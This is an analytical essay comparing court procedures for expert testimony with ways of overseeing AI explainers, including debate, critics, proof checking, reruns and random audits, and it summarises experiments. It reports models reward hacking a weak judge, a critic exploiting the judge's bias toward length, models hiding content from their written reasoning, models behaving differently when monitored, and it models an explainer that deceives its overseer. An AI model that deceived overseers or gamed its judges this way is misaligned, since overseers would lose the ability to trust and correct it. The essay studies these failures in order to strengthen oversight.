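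Debate beat consultancy on every type of question. When only the debaters could see a text, most judges also did better with a debate than alone, though they did better still when they read the text themselves. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, but the weakest judge did worse with a debate than alone, as did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. Extra rounds of debate made no clear difference.

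Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, and they also compared debate with open consultancy, the setup closest to a neutral explainer. On questions about a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

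Judges tended to follow an open consultant whether it was right or wrong. Debate had the important advantage of making them much better at rejecting wrong answers, though they also accepted somewhat fewer right ones.

If debate leads a judge to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the AI system is right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers from a single adviser. With a debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones.

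| How often the AI system is right | Judge's accuracy with a single adviser | Judge's accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 66% |
| 78% | 72% | 72% |
| 84% | 77% | 74% |

In the last row, the judge would do better still, at 84%, by accepting every answer, but would then catch none of the system's mistakes. In a discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Roger described open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, but it cannot catch mistakes in those beliefs.

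### An adviser that is right three times out of four

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how people cope with an adviser of this kind. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People first answered alone, then questioned an AI system that they knew was usually right. Before the experiment, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

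People's accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the system's own 75%. They rejected some of its mistakes, but also too many of its right answers.

Half the participants first read arguments from the system for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate when the system's original answer was wrong. The trade-off resembles the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Arguments for both sides protect people from a bad adviser but may do little for them when the adviser is good.

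In 72 of the 192 cases where the system was originally wrong, people still got the right answer. In 20 of these, the system supported the right answer throughout the conversation instead of its original one. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together what the system told them, or both. Questioning an AI system can therefore expose mistakes, at least when its answers are inconsistent. Mistakes that a system defends consistently would be harder to catch this way.

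In a second study, people read the system's long answers and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, makes oversight harder. If an overseer starts out thinking the AI system is probably right, independent research may only make them more certain.

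An experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had been more encouraging, because people working with an AI system did better than the people or the system did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that people had probably done well partly by answering the questions they already knew the answers to and deferring to the system on the rest. This strategy stops working once the system knows everything its overseer knows.

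### People with strong beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate works on people who already have views on the subject. They asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and participants could question them.

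Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate but improved the sceptics' accuracy by 5 points, so the difference between debate and consultancy for sceptics could be due to chance.

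People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the truth, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so even after a debate, people's confidence was only slightly more informative than that.

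The consultancy results are more interesting when split by whether the consultant was right.

| Person's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | People right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

People who disagreed with the consultant changed their answer in about 60% of sessions. That looks more like deference than the resistance that Rahman and colleagues say disagreement often caused. These people did show some sensitivity to whether the consultant was right, since a correct consultant changed their minds about 75% of the time and an incorrect one about 51%.

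These numbers also allow a rough comparison with a neutral explainer. People were right in 84% of all sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with an incorrect one. At those rates, they would have been right about 70% of the time with an adviser that was itself right 70% of the time, the same as with debate, and about 79% of the time with one that was right 90% of the time. The real figures might be a little lower, because an AI system that chooses its own answers makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where people are also less likely to notice them. Even so, debate's 10-point lead over consultancy could easily disappear if the single adviser knew the subject well.

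### Debate on unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or looked into them and decided they were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant, with up to 100 words per turn in the debates. The researchers collected 507 judgments from people without expertise in these subjects, who chose a statement before and after reading.

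| How people decided | At first | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, alone | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

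People who judged debates alone improved by a statistically significant 16 percentage points. But they started below 50%, so people who ignored the debate and guessed again would also have improved. The percentages imply a group of only 92 people, so their true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be between about 47% and 67%. Reassuringly, the people who later joined a discussion started at 52% and still rose to 63% after reading a debate, although that gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

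Even if the 57.6% figure is correct, that level of accuracy is a weak basis for a decision. An overseer who approved or rejected 100 pieces of research at that rate would get about 42 wrong, compared with about 50 by flipping a coin. In Goldman's terms, a verdict from such a judge multiplies the odds by only about 1.4.

Majority voting helped somewhat. If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 61% of the time, close to what Carro and colleagues found. Getting to 90% this way would take about 70 people, and probably more in practice, because people who read the same misleading argument tend to make the same mistake.

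Giving more weight to confident people produced the best result, 65.3%. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. But they gave only about 28% of the answers, so an overseer who acted only on these would need another way to settle the rest.

Discussion added nothing in Carro and colleagues' experiment, although it had made Salerno and colleagues' mock jurors much better at telling a strong expert from a weak one. Carro's groups talked for ten minutes at most. Unlike those groups, Salerno's juries had also heard a lawyer point out flaws before they began, which may have given them something specific to talk about.

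### AI systems as judges

A debate takes a person several minutes to read, so developers who need millions of judgments would prefer AI judges. Carro and colleagues' AI judges gained little. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other large models showed no significant change.

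Many of the facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so they had little to learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. In this condition, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. Instructing a model to hold a belief is an imperfect substitute for the model actually holding it, since the model may stay wrong only because it is following the instruction.

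Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. It is unclear how much of that accuracy came from the debate and how much from the model's training.

### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate as a source of training labels. Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that a judge marks as correct, so a judge who approves wrong answers teaches the model to give more of them. In this experiment, one AI, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for it. A second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed and explained why. A weaker AI judge then marked the solution as correct or incorrect.

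Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer. This is the fairer test that Roger had asked for. In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions. Judges in those pairings approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected no more of the right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

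In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges often summarised its criticism without testing it. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. This explanation rests on only five pairings, and the researchers call it a hypothesis.

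Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing. The procedure also resembles a trial less than its name suggests, because Elasky's critic could agree with the proposer, unlike an expert hired to disagree. The judge could therefore learn something from the critic's disagreement. The critic was more like the second expert a German judge can appoint after reading a private report.

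### What happens when debaters train to win

Most of these experiments used existing models, but a model that practises thousands of times against the same judge might learn the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. A model earned rewards when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used to check whether the solutions were right.

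With no critic, the model's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then began to fall, while the judge's approval kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking. This result partly answers Roger's question about what a single adviser does when it trains to convince.

A critic made the judge much harder to fool. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap to that result. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain because, on a problem with no known answer, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and would not know when to stop training.

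The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long criticisms. In early runs its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes fully. They think that without some such restriction, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge.

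### Obfuscated arguments and questions nobody can answer

A wrong argument can be so long and tangled that even an opponent who knows the conclusion is false can't find the flaw. AI researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose a debater presents a 200-step calculation that a bridge is safe, and one step is wrong. The honest debater has a different calculation showing that the bridge will fail, but can't tell which of the 200 steps is wrong. The judge hears a detailed argument from one side, while the other can only insist that it contains a mistake. If the judge checked steps at random, they would have to check 190 of them for a 95% chance of finding the mistake.

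Hidden-text experiments mostly avoid this problem, because one quotation can settle the question. A long proof or a large program may have no single passage that does the same. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate to handle obfuscated arguments, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes their analysis of the conditions under which such debates stay reliable. Their result is mathematical, and it is not yet clear how often real research questions meet those conditions.

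Debate also can't supply knowledge that neither side has. When a question has two possible answers, one debater always defends the right one, but it may give bad reasons. On Kenton and colleagues' questions about images, the debating model would have chosen the right answer only 71% of the time, and debate did not significantly improve on the judge's own answers.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different safeguard for a person with one AI adviser. The person accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim however the adviser behaves. For example, an AI system tells a conference organiser that a schedule has no conflicts. If there are 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random against the records, a faulty schedule will fail at least 5% of the time. Repeating the check makes a faulty schedule less likely to pass every time,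 and the organiser never has to judge how convincing the adviser sounds.

The checks can reject a good schedule because people make mistakes. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and any slip causes a rejection, a good schedule has about a 67% chance of passing 20 checks. The method also works only if claims break down into small, checkable parts and someone knows how likely each check is to catch a false claim. Zhang and colleagues have tested related procedures only with AI systems in the person's role, and the results varied by task and by pair of models.

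## Which courtroom arrangements work when the experts are AI systems

Most arrangements courts have tried depend on something scarce, such as a judge who can recognise good science or a second expert who would notice the first one's mistakes. AI explainers make some of these easy to get, but the rest are as scarce as before.

| Arrangement | How lay decision-makers fared | What it needs | Can AI explainers supply it? |
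|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeping by judges (United States) | Judges admitted sound and flawed experiments equally often | A gatekeeper who can tell sound work from unsound | Yes, where an automatic check exists |
| Rival experts (mock trials) | Jurors often became more sceptical, not more sensitive | Experts with different blind spots, and a judge who can follow them | A second expert is cheap, but different blind spots are rare |
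| Penalties and checking (laboratory) | Listeners did much better, even on difficult problems | Someone who can establish the right answer | Yes, in training on questions with known answers |
| Blinded experts | Jurors trusted them more, but nobody has shown that they are more accurate | An expert who cannot tell which answer the client wants | Yes for the prompt, no for the training |
| Panels of neutral scientists (breast implants) | Two panels agreed on the main question, and one cost $2.1 million | Unbiased specialists with time to spare | Time is cheap, but lack of bias is hard to establish |
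| Experts chosen by the court (Germany) | Courts reportedly followed them in 95% of cases | A way to learn that other specialists disagree | Partly, by asking several different models |
| Experts questioned together (Australia) | Judges liked it, but nobody has measured accuracy | Experts who state exactly where they differ | Probably, if the overseer asks for it |
| One expert for both sides (England) | It probably led to earlier settlements | A question on which most specialists agree | Yes, for well-established subjects |
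| Expert access to records (Horizon) | A judge found the faults once both sides' experts could read the error log | Logs, and outsiders who may read them | Only if the developer allows it |
| AI debate | AI judges were right 76% of the time about a hidden story, and people 57.6% on unfamiliar science | Evidence that the judge can check | Yes for quotations, often not for long arguments |

Perceived fairness gives courts another reason to allow rival experts, one that has little to do with accuracy. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) summarises research finding that people often see adversarial procedures as fairer, while judge-led procedures aim more directly at the truth. A litigant who loses without having called an expert may feel cheated, but that concern doesn't apply to an AI debater, which has no case of its own to lose. An overseer can therefore choose between a debate and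 a single explainer mainly on accuracy and cost.

### Two AI experts can share a mistake

A second human expert may charge hundreds of dollars an hour, while a second AI explainer costs about as much as the first. But a second opinion is useful only if it might catch a mistake in the first, and recent measurements suggest that AI systems often miss the same things.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means one model's errors don't help predict another's and 1 means the models err on exactly the same questions.

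If two models are each wrong with probability q and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is q + ρ(1 − q). With q at 0.08 and ρ at 0.56, that chance is about 60%, compared with 8% if the errors were independent.

Getting the second opinion from another company's model does not solve the problem. On the same test, the average correlation between leading models from different providers was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

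Larger panels don't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent ones. On one set of questions, when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, although nine independent models of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

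Models can also agree on the same wrong answer when there are several wrong answers to choose from. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. This is a point in favour of debate over voting, because a model in the minority could explain why the others are wrong, although this would help only if the judge could recognise a good explanation.

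The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

An overseer could look for a second model that is less similar to the first. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. When they added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves, so the extra independence did not make up for the small models' lower accuracy. A small model may also be a poor critic, since Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from a critic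 that was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose between models of similar ability. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which shows how many patterns the answers share. Among pairs drawn from 38 models, even the pairs with the least similar patterns agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

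### Blinding and repeated questioning

Robertson's blinded expert needs an intermediary and a list of specialists who are willing to testify for either side. Blinding an AI explainer is much easier, because the overseer can leave the desired answer out of the prompt. The overseer can supply a company's drug trial data without the company's name and ask what the data show, instead of asking for confirmation that the drug is safe. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that rules of this kind can be built into teams of AI systems as limits. For example, the program that checks an analysis might never receive the message in which a manager asked for a particular result.

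Hiding the wanted answer from an AI explainer does not remove every source of bias. *Great Models Think Alike* found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. This resembles an allegiance effect, and hiding which model produced the work would not help if the judge is responding to the work itself. Leaving information out of the prompt also can't remove what the explainer learned in training, such as a tendency to speak well of its developer's products.

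An overseer can test for these leanings. Murrie and colleagues had to recruit 108 experts and pretend to hire them to show that the client's identity affected their scores. With an AI explainer, an overseer could submit the same file a thousand times, changing only the client company's name, and count how often the conclusion changes. The overseer should keep a record of every run, because someone who can ask repeatedly could report only the answer they like.

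Repeated questioning exposes inconsistency, but a model can be consistently wrong. Overseers have therefore also relied on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which is a little like reading an expert's notes. This reasoning is becoming less useful to them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

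AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without writing down any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These details come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, describes OpenAI research that also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

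The written reasoning can still be informative. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps. AISI tested whether models could hide content when told to, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. However, an overseer can no longer assume that a hard problem forces a model to write out its reasoning. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, which weakens the case for relying on their track records.

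### Penalties become training signals

A developer can imitate Boudreau and McCubbins's penalties by lowering a model's reward whenever it gives a wrong answer in training. This changes the model itself and every copy of it, whereas a fine only gives a human expert a reason to behave differently.

Training can also reduce honest mistakes, which a penalty for lying cannot deter, because the developer can lower the reward for any wrong answer, deliberate or not.

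As in court, the difficulty is that someone has to know which answers are wrong. If the developer relies on a weaker AI judge for this, the model may learn to satisfy the judge, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiment on maths problems. Adding a critic reduced this problem but did not remove it. Elasky and colleagues also describe a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the system. In all four games, success became less likely as the system grew stronger.

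Even accurate penalties apply only to what the developer checks. If a developer checks the numbers in a model's reports but never checks its descriptions of their limitations, training will improve the numbers and may leave the descriptions misleading.

### When the developer controls the evidence

Seema Misra's expert could not test his suspicions about Horizon without Fujitsu's records. An overseer of AI research could be in an even weaker position, because one company may have built both the system that did the research and the system that explains it, and may also hold both systems' logs.

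METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a current example of this problem, although its experts were people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

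Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted, and disclose whether its findings depended on that material. Unlike Misra's jury, readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still cannot check the estimate.

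An earlier risk report from Anthropic shows why access matters. The public version, released in August, described AI's speed-up of the company's research as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to the twofold threshold.

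A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Courts often settle disputes over trade secrets this way, by letting the other side's experts read documents they are not allowed to publish. A confidential copy would meet Anthropic's stated concern about competitors, provided the committee kept it secret.

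The terms of access vary between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. In September 2026 the company declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). An English or American litigant can ask a judge to order the other side to hand over its records, but METR has to negotiate for access, as would anyone who wanted to test a company's AI explainer.

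### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when a neutral explainer is better than a debate. Suppose every question has two possible answers. The explainer gives the right one with probability r, and the overseer follows its advice with probability f, whether the advice is good or bad. The overseer can be right by following good advice or by rejecting bad advice, so:

accuracy = rf + (1 − r)(1 − f)

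If a neutral explainer is right with probability r and the overseer follows 90% of its advice, the overseer is right with probability 0.1 + 0.8r. AI judges in Akbir Khan and colleagues' experiment were right 76% of the time after a debate, so the neutral explainer does better only if r is above 0.825. That comparison favors debate, because Khan's debaters could quote from a story the judge had not read. The explainer would need to be right only about 60% of the time to match the 57.6% that people achieved on unfamiliar science.

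An overseer who can't tell good advice from bad does best to follow all of it, as long as r is above one half. Accuracy is then r, and the overseer adds nothing. This may be common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI system that was better than they were typically did worse than the system alone.

Deception can eliminate the explainer's advantage over the debate. Suppose the explainer is right 95% of the time when it is honest and 5% of the time when it is trying to mislead. If it is always honest, an overseer who follows 90% of its advice is right 86% of the time. If it deceives on a share d of questions, its overall reliability is 0.95 − 0.9d. When d is about 14%, reliability falls to 0.825 and the explainer no longer has an advantage.

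An average like this gives every question equal weight. If a system deceived the overseer on only 2% of questions, the overseer would still be right about 85% of the time, well above the accuracy with debate, even if those 2% were the questions about whether the system is safe.

A gate can help when an explainer is not reliable enough. Suppose 77% of its accounts are sound (r = 0.77), and a test passes 90% of sound accounts and 30% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 accounts, 693 sound and 69 unsound ones pass, so 91% of the accounts the overseer hears are sound. The overseer's accuracy on these questions rises from 72% to 83%. If the gate passed 50% of both kinds, r would stay at 0.77 and the overseer would have fewer accounts to use. American judges who admitted sound and flawed experiments equally often were using this second kind of gate.

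The useful gate still leaves 238 questions without an account. If the overseer guesses on those, overall accuracy is 75%, slightly below the debate's accuracy. If the overseer holds debates on them and gets 76% right, overall accuracy is 81%. In practice it would probably be lower, because questions that produce unsound accounts also tend to be hard to debate.

Debate helps the judge less when the debaters make the same errors. Suppose each debater, asked privately, would be wrong on 23% of questions. When at least one of them understands the question, the judge is right 76% of the time. When both believe the wrong answer, one still has to defend the right answer, but gives poor reasons for it, and the judge is right only 30% of the time.

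| Relationship between the debaters' errors | Questions on which both are mistaken | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 74% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 15% | 69% |
| Identical | 23% | 65% |

A single explainer with the same error rate and no gate would leave the overseer right 72% of the time. The debate does better than that if the debaters' errors are independent, but worse if their errors are as correlated as those of the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test. The 30% is an assumption. If judges were instead right half the time when both debaters were mistaken, the debate and the single explainer would do about equally well at a correlation of 0.56. Most debate experiments, including the one by Carro and colleagues, use two copies of one model, which puts them near the bottom row.

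### A proof that a computer has checked

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

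No jury could follow such a proof, and no specialist could read it line by line in a day. But a proof checker will almost always catch an unsound proof, however unreliable the system that wrote it. The overseer therefore doesn't need a debate about whether the steps are valid, and should not reject a proof that passes just because an explainer describes it badly.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the formal theorem may still not match the claim people care about. Someone has to read the statement the computer checked and confirm that it matches the explainer's description. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and many mathematicians know it well.

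It is harder to state a theorem that covers everything that matters when the subject is software. Suppose an AI system proves that a program never sends a user's password over the internet. The proof could be flawless even if the program saves the password in a file that anyone can open, because the theorem doesn't mention files. Whether the theorem leaves out something important is a good subject for a debate, because its statement is much shorter than the proof, and a critic who notices a gap can explain it in one sentence that the overseer can check.

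### An experiment that someone can rerun

In most empirical research, no check perfectly separates true findings from false ones, but someone can often repeat the work. Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method makes models more accurate, and suppose 77% of its reports of this kind are true. An independent team repeats each experiment and confirms 90% of the true results and 5% of the false ones. A confirmed result is then about 98% likely to be true.

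The rerun has to avoid repeating the original mistake. If the second team uses the same faulty code or contaminated data, it might confirm 60% of the false results, and a confirmed result would be only about 83% likely to be true. An overseer without technical training can ask who wrote the rerun's code, where the data came from, and whether a different model designed the rerun. The breast implant panels had a similar limitation, because they based their shared conclusion on much of the same research.

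Questioning experts together is a useful model for AI explainers. Two explainers could write a joint statement that lists what they agree on and names a measurement that would settle each disagreement. Experts in a lawsuit usually have to argue over existing studies, but an AI research team can often run the missing experiment. When it does, the overseer doesn't have to decide which explainer sounds more convincing.

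A successful rerun confirms the result but not the explainer's interpretation of it. The new training method may work on small models, but the explainer's claim that it will work on large ones is still a guess. Explainers should therefore report the result and the interpretation separately, and the overseer should give the interpretation much less weight.

### A conceptual argument about safety

Some of the most important questions about AI have no proof or experiment to settle them. A developer might argue that its new model is safe to release because it is not capable enough to evade its monitors and has no motive to try. Specialists define the terms in each step of this argument differently, and the only conclusive test would be to release the model.

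In May, METR (2026) reviewed an argument of this type from Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI that automates research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also thought the argument overlooked ways AI could greatly speed up research at an earlier stage.

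A lay overseer could follow several of these criticisms. Someone with no expertise in AI can ask how many people answered a survey, for example. It is harder to notice that an argument has left out a possibility, because nothing in the text points to it, and a critic trained on similar material might overlook it too.

Splitting the argument into small steps is not a reliable solution. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

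A weak argument can also have a true conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An overseer who asked only whether the models were safe would have missed that disagreement.

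None of the courtroom arrangements solves this problem, but some would make it easier to see. The English rule that experts must summarise the range of opinion would stop an explainer from presenting one school of thought as the whole field. A joint statement would show which premises the conclusion depends on. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes another aid, a separate AI system that follows the conversation and can privately warn the person. This system resembles the technical advisers Judge Jones appointed in Oregon and shares their weakness, which is that the person being advised cannot easily tell when the adviser is wrong.

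Courts also rely on the burden of proof when they can't resolve a question. The women who sued over breast implants lost many of their claims because they had to show that silicone caused disease and the evidence was not there. A regulator could put the burden on the developer, so that an unresolved argument about safety would count against release. This would give developers a reason to turn conceptual claims into testable ones, though it would not make the overseer any better at judging the argument.

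### Thousands of questions at once

Courts can use elaborate procedures because they apply them to few questions. The national breast implant panel spent three years on one subject. AI systems may produce thousands of research claims in a week. If a person needs 10 minutes to read a debate, reading 1,000 debates would take about 170 hours, or a month's work.

Having two explainers check every claim and a person review only those on which they disagree would save time, but it is risky because both explainers can make the same error. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no claims, each explainer is wrong on 80 of them, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

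| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which both are wrong | 6 | 48 |
| Claims on which they disagree, which a person reviews | 147 | 64 |
| The first explainer's errors that a person could catch | 74 | 32 |

With correlated errors, 48 false claims pass without anyone looking at them, compared with 6 if the errors were independent. Yet the system looks as if it is working better, because the person has less than half as much to read. Trials similarly miss mistakes that everyone shares, because nobody sues over them and juries mostly hear questions on which the two sides disagree.

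The overseer therefore needs to check a random sample of the claims on which the explainers agree. In this example they agree on 936 claims, of which about 5% are false. A careful check of 60 would find about three mistakes on average, enough to show that a claim can be false even when the explainers agree on it. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share.

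Random checks can also deter or expose deception, provided the explainer commits to its answers before learning which ones the overseer will check. Suppose an explainer gives 200 experimental results, of which 10 are fabricated. If the overseer reruns 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one fabrication is about 66%. With 40 reruns, it is about 90%. The overseer can then reject or investigate the whole batch without finding all ten.

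This leaves the most demanding procedures for the few questions that need them. A proof checker can check every formal proof, and reruns can cover a random sample of experiments and any that would lead to an important decision. A safety argument about a major release deserves something closer to a trial, with outside specialists, access to the developer's records and enough time to use them. Spending eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, would be impractical for most claims, but it is short compared with the breast implant litigation.
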